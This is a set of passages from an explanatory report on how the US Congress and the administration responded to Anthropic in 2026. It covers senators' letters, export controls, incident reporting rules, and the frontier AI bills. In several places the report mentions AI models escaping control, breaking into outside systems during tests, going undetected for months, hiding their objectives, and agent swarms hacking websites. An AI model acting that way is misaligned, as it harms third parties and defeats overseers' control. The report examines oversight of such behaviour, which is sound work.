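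Much of Hawley's concern was about children, jobs and data centers raising electricity bills, rather than extinction. In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, he said that talking to parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots had convinced him that Congress must act. He was sure the AI companies would "get filthy rich", but doubted that workers and children would benefit. As a possible presidential candidate in 2028, he also has an interest in finding an issue that appeals beyond his party.

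Cruz and Hawley both distrust the big AI companies, but Cruz is wary of regulation because he fears the companies will write the rules, while Hawley fears what they will do without rules. They disagreed before Coxon's resignation, when Hawley opposed Cruz's attempts to stop states from regulating AI. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Senators Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed those attempts.

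In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove Cruz's proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Moreno voted with the majority, but so did Cruz once the proposal had failed, so the vote is weak evidence of Moreno's views. Tillis, who later rejected the word "hoax", cast the only vote to keep the ban.

The day after Coxon resigned, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session of Congress on AI and "what the future of the U.S. looks like", Solender reported. She cited the scale of the change but named no particular rule for the session to adopt. The House left for the elections the following week without holding a special session.

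Outside Congress, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the *War Room* podcast, wanted to go further than Hawley. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. He and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. That day Wallstreetcn, which published 李's article, named both men as supporters of a slowdown.

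Bannon also feared for jobs, telling Axios in May 2025 that AI would "eviscerate" the entry-level jobs that people under 30 depend on. Amodei, the main source for the same article, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Bannon thus agreed with Amodei about the dangers of AI more than most Republican senators did, although he wanted a ban and Amodei was building the technology.

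### Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration

Republicans had been hearing Anthropic described as a political opponent for nearly a year before Moreno wrote his letter. Sacks had accused it of fear-mongering and of making "woke AI". Amodei responded with a long statement, which 404 Media covered in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He said that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company supported American leadership in AI, but the hostility continued.

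In early 2026 Anthropic angered the Pentagon by refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Tangermann, in *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad*, writes that the feud reportedly began after it emerged that Claude had been used in US attacks on Venezuela. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's software and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The military still kept using Claude in its attacks on Iran.

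The government normally reserves that label for companies that a foreign adversary might use to get into American systems. On 5 March, retired officers, former officials and policy experts of both parties protested in a letter to the armed services committees, which appears in Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The signatories included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They said it was a "category error" to use the label to punish an American company for keeping its safeguards, and asked Congress itself to set the limits on military AI.

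In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump, had not given him "dictator-style praise", and supported regulation. An administration official told Axios that in a classified setting "you can't trust Claude isn't secretly carrying out Dario's agenda". Talks resumed within a week of the memo but did not settle the dispute, and Anthropic later told investors in its prospectus that it was fighting the label in court.

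After this, a Republican who heard Amodei call for a slowdown in September could easily take it as part of his long argument with Trump. It is harder to say how much that argument influenced any individual senator. The passages of Moreno's letter that Stan quotes are about Amodei's warnings and the IPO, not the Pentagon.

The second dispute was over export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on 12 June on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, joined two California Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, in asking the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. They also asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*.

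The controls had ended by the time Anthropic issued its prospectus, which warned investors that the controls might return. Uncertainty about the policy lasted longer than the lawmakers had hoped. In August, two months after their letter, Senator Warner's office still called the government's treatment of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard" in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Another Senate letter that month, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, asked for an explanation within 30 days and argued that a proper system for evaluating models needed a law.

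The export controls also complicate Trump's claim of a hoax. Three months before he mocked Anthropic's warnings, his government had treated two of the company's models as dangerous enough to restrict. He could correctly answer that a model can threaten national security without threatening to wipe out humanity. But the controls weaken his argument that existing powers made new law unnecessary, because even Republicans in Congress could not tell what rules the government was applying.

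## What could Congress require of Anthropic?

Congress could require a great deal of Anthropic by passing a law, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one on frontier AI. Its members can still write letters, which Amodei is free to ignore, and its committees can issue subpoenas that he must obey.

### What a letter can do

A senator's letter has no legal force. Amodei's reasons for answering one are political, because the senator may later vote on a bill that affects Anthropic, question him at a hearing or complain to reporters. A committee can invite Amodei to testify, and he can decline, as Altman did for Senator Hawley's September hearing on rogue agents. The committee can then issue a subpoena that orders him to appear or hand over documents, and he would risk prosecution for contempt of Congress if he defied it.

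A committee subpoena normally requires the approval of the chair or a majority of the members, so the majority party controls the process. Republicans held the majority in 2026, and Moreno was the only Republican in the table below, so he had the best chance of persuading a chair from his own party to hold a hearing on his complaint. He sat on the Banking Committee, which covers share sales, and the Commerce Committee, which covers AI policy, and either could hold one.

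Congressional committees can act quickly when their members are angry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a week of hostile House and Senate hearings at which members questioned Jensen Huang about Nvidia chips that had reached China. They thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely, and the Banking Committee had arranged to question the commerce secretary on 17 December. The coverage shows no similar response to Moreno's letter in the two months after he sent it.

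| Sender | Date in 2026 | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 10 August | Pause AI development | None |
| Casar | 10 August and 2 September | Logs and full answers about security incidents | 15 September, in the second letter |
| Moreno | 5 October | Put more emphasis on AI's benefits, national security and defence | None reported |
| Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin | 27 October | Report incidents in which models escaped control or got around safeguards | 11 November |

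Sanders (2026) wrote to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Like Moreno, he accused Amodei of inconsistency, but he wanted Amodei to act on the warnings instead of softening them. He quoted a 2023 promise by Anthropic to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Sanders warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did nothing, and he followed up with a bill six weeks later.

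Casar asked for the kind of detail a regulator would want. Anthropic had told him that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. That is about one in 47,000, but the rate means little unless we know how many of those runs gave a model a chance to reach an outside system. Casar therefore asked which models, dates and types of test the figure covered, and whether Anthropic could now say there had been no other incidents. He also asked whether it would delay training runs or releases until METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, had finished its review.

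Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, senior Democrats on the House energy and commerce, science, and judiciary committees, wrote to five companies, including Anthropic. They asked for a list of past incidents and continuing notice of new ones. According to 杨, they wanted notice within 48 hours of discovery, or 24 hours if an incident involved critical infrastructure. California law already required notice within 24 hours, but only for incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As 杨 pointed out, the request did not create a new legal duty.

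### The rules already in force

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up the main federal arrangement. A company can let the government examine a new model before its public release, but the order does not require it to. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a press release from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office, calls this a "voluntary pre-release review framework".

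Officials had earlier planned something much stricter. According to 李's summary of Warren and Blumenthal's account, the May draft from the Office of the National Cyber Director called for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation, then 75 days of testing by a restricted group of users, for a total of four and a half months. After the plan became voluntary and narrower, Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly took their own concerns to Trump, and officials cut the testing window from 90 days to 30.

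Even a voluntary review can work much like a licence. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the government its plans and, at officials' request, released the model only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI could in principle have refused to wait, but the Commerce Department had put export controls on two of Anthropic's models less than a month earlier, so every developer knew the government had other ways to stop a release.

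The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei signed in late September, is weaker still. Trump called it morally binding. Warren and Blumenthal cited reports that Zuckerberg had been central to shaping it and that Huang had helped win over other companies. They argued that such a promise could not replace enforceable rules, and they were right that a regulator cannot enforce a purely moral obligation.

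On 4 October, the day before Moreno's letter, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Congress has set no penalty for missing that deadline.

The binding safety rules for Anthropic come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace, so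 the embarrassment of breaking the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

As a public company, Anthropic must also publish audited accounts every year and tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. But the incident rule mainly concerns attacks on a company's own systems and data, so Anthropic might not have to report under this rule if Claude broke into somebody else's computers.

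### The main bills

Five proposals would turn some of these promises into legal duties. Congress moved slowly on AI before the elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Solender reported that Speaker Johnson did not intend to take up AI before the six-week recess. The state law entries below show whether each proposal would leave stronger state rules in place.

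| Proposal | Sponsors | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | No override reported | Before the Senate; sponsors requested a vote in September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No override reported | Unveiled 23 September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Stronger state laws stand | New version of a bill from July |
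| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Stronger state laws stand | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Stronger state laws stand | Discussion draft |

**The Hawley–Blumenthal bill** would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. As introduced in 2025, it would put the program in the Department of Energy and bar Anthropic from deploying its most advanced models unless it joined the program. In September 2026 the two senators told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited the swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites. Solender noted that most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill with a sponsor from each party has an advantage.

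**The Sanders–Casar bill** goes furthest. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, Anthropic would have to submit a plan before developing a covered model and get the department's approval before releasing it.

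The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but how much it would ban depends on how the department interprets that list. Anthropic has told investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives. If occasional deception in a test is enough, the ban could cover models that millions of people use now. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

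**The FRONTIER Act** began as part of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated in June. On 23 July, they and two more sponsors from each party introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised Congress for going from draft to bill in seven weeks.

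The July version would put Anthropic on a public register of developers and require it to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, and would license independent verification organisations to check on developers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

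- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or removes them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The deception clause sensibly exempts deception inside a designed evaluation, because testers deliberately try to provoke it. But Anthropic's models got into outside companies' systems during tests. Officials would probably have to treat a similar break-in as a loss of control to make Anthropic report it.

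A short reporting deadline also helps only after someone notices the problem. Casar complained that Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, until the company searched its records following OpenAI's disclosure. If the 72 hours start at discovery, the law would have required Anthropic to report in late July, when it disclosed the incidents anyway. Evaluators who could read the logs in April might have found the earliest incident much sooner.

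Trahan's revised version keeps outside verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would create a licensing system. Anthropic could not release an advanced model without approval, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. It would still be a substantial change, because Anthropic now has to guess what will satisfy officials, whereas a statute can set out what a company must prove and let it challenge a refusal.

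**The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside Anthropic to test its models before it released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and Anthropic would be liable for unintended actions they took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors published the outline on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December.

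The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpreted as letting it ban fully automated AI research. Moreno wrote that managing the risks of frontier AI need not mean pausing development. A limit on capability growth is not a pause, but it could still reduce the American lead he wants to keep.

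Any such limit needs a way to measure capability, and the leading developers don't agree on one. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If CAISI chose a poor measure, companies could comply with the limit while their models became more dangerous.

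Hashim and colleagues called the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but criticised its timetable. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Amodei worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027.

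### Should federal law override state law?

The proposals have changed most on preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. The plan that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025 would originally have frozen state AI rules for ten years. The Great American AI Act would have overridden some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared overrode stronger state laws, a change they called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

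The July version of the FRONTIER Act was a compromise. According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. For example, a state could still have restricted a chatbot for children, but could not have written new rules for auditing the model behind it.

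Companies argue for preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. This argument is weak for reporting deadlines, since a company can satisfy every state by meeting the shortest one. It is stronger where laws define the same danger differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident, a condition the Great American AI Act did not include. A series of smaller cyberattacks might count under the federal definition but not the state ones, so a developer could need two assessments of the same model.

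The main objection is that Congress could replace strong state rules with a weak federal one and then take years to improve it. A federal minimum, or floor, avoids this because states can still add to it. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

But a bill that sets only a minimum federal standard may lose votes. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said some members of Congress have deep reservations about AI legislation that does not also constrain regulation. Obernolte is not sponsoring the revised FRONTIER Act, which leaves stronger state laws in place, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not give preemption as his reason.

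Moreno's vote against the 2025 plan is weak evidence of his view of the newer bills. That plan would have stopped states from regulating but set no federal safety standard, so a senator could oppose it and still support a national rulebook. 李's account of Moreno's letter does not mention state law.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Anthropic was already lobbying for legislation when Moreno wrote his letter. In June it published a set of proposals called the Advanced AI Framework, which its staff then promoted to federal and state lawmakers. On 16 October, eleven days after the letter, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety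 Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. They would have to report any imminent risk of the kinds named in the bill within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Cimino said the Commerce Department could then ask a federal court to block the model. To win, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

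Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called this much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* said the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency that could stop such a model. Cimino disputed that, saying the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers.

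Cimino defended the threshold by noting that it came directly from California law. But California uses those numbers to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may stop a model. A high threshold is reasonable for deciding which dangers belong in a company's safety plan, but if it also limits an emergency power, officials may have to wait until they can prove that a disaster is close.

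The word "imminent" matters even more than the numbers. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within the next ten years, and he thought current models were low-risk. A court could accept his estimate and still find no imminent danger from the model under review. The draft therefore offered the government little help against the gradual loss of control that worries some Anthropic staff.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to making the government go to court before taking down a model. Cimino had compared the process to emergency action on workplace safety and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to act at once and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that the workplace safety regulator can already get a temporary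 order without notifying the company, which makes Cimino's comparison a poor defence of a slower procedure.

Cimino had a fair point that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, since the government had labeled it a supply-chain risk after its dispute with the Pentagon. Quick court review after a temporary halt would address that concern without leaving a dangerous model available during the review.

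The evaluators were another weakness. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but an evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Mowshowitz thought an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

Within days, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the language on preemption to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He was also willing to reconsider the risk threshold. He said the draft left out Amodei's pacing proposals partly because they were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

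On 7 December Amodei distanced himself from the draft. He said his team had written it after some congressional offices asked for legislative language, that the team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's endorsement in October. It also describes a serious lapse by a chief executive who had spent the autumn asking Congress to regulate his industry.

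By then Amodei had made stronger proposals under his own name. In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. The draft bill had dealt with a model's release or use. A power over training would let the government act before the model was built.

Amodei also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Anthropic produced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each new model out of that work for half the time until the next, although researchers could keep using the older one. This would slow recursive self-improvement without stopping it. The wait is two to three times as long as the testing window in Executive Order 14409, though the order concerns public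 release and not a company's own research.

The November proposals are closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's October draft. Both the proposals and the Act include evaluators inside companies and some control over the speed of development. The idea that Amodei wanted only a weak federal law to shield his company therefore fits the October draft better than what he asked for six weeks later.

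### After the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027. The change will affect investigations sooner than it affects the law. The senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair, so Warren is likely to lead the Banking Committee, while Moreno will sit in the minority. Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin are likely to chair their House committees. If Anthropic's answers to their October letter were incomplete, they could then issue subpoenas. Representative Ted Lieu has also proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which could investigate the whole subject without dividing it among existing committees.

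Passing a law will be harder. Bills from the old Congress expire when the new one begins, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most will need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could veto anything that passed, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats will therefore need Republican votes, or will have to attach AI rules to something Trump wants to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

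That makes the SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor more important than a single vote usually is. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the Republican co-sponsor of Lieu's kill-switch bill, has argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Moreno could support that position without abandoning anything reported from his letter.

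Pressure for legislation continued after the elections. On 25 November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on safety alarms inside frontier AI companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). Trahan has argued that her party cannot wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver guardrails.

None of these accounts links Moreno's letter to a change in any bill. The letter cannot have prompted Anthropic to draft its own bill, because the company was already circulating the text by September. Six weeks after Moreno complained to Amodei about his AI warnings, Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act, citing recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" as reasons for Congress to act quickly.
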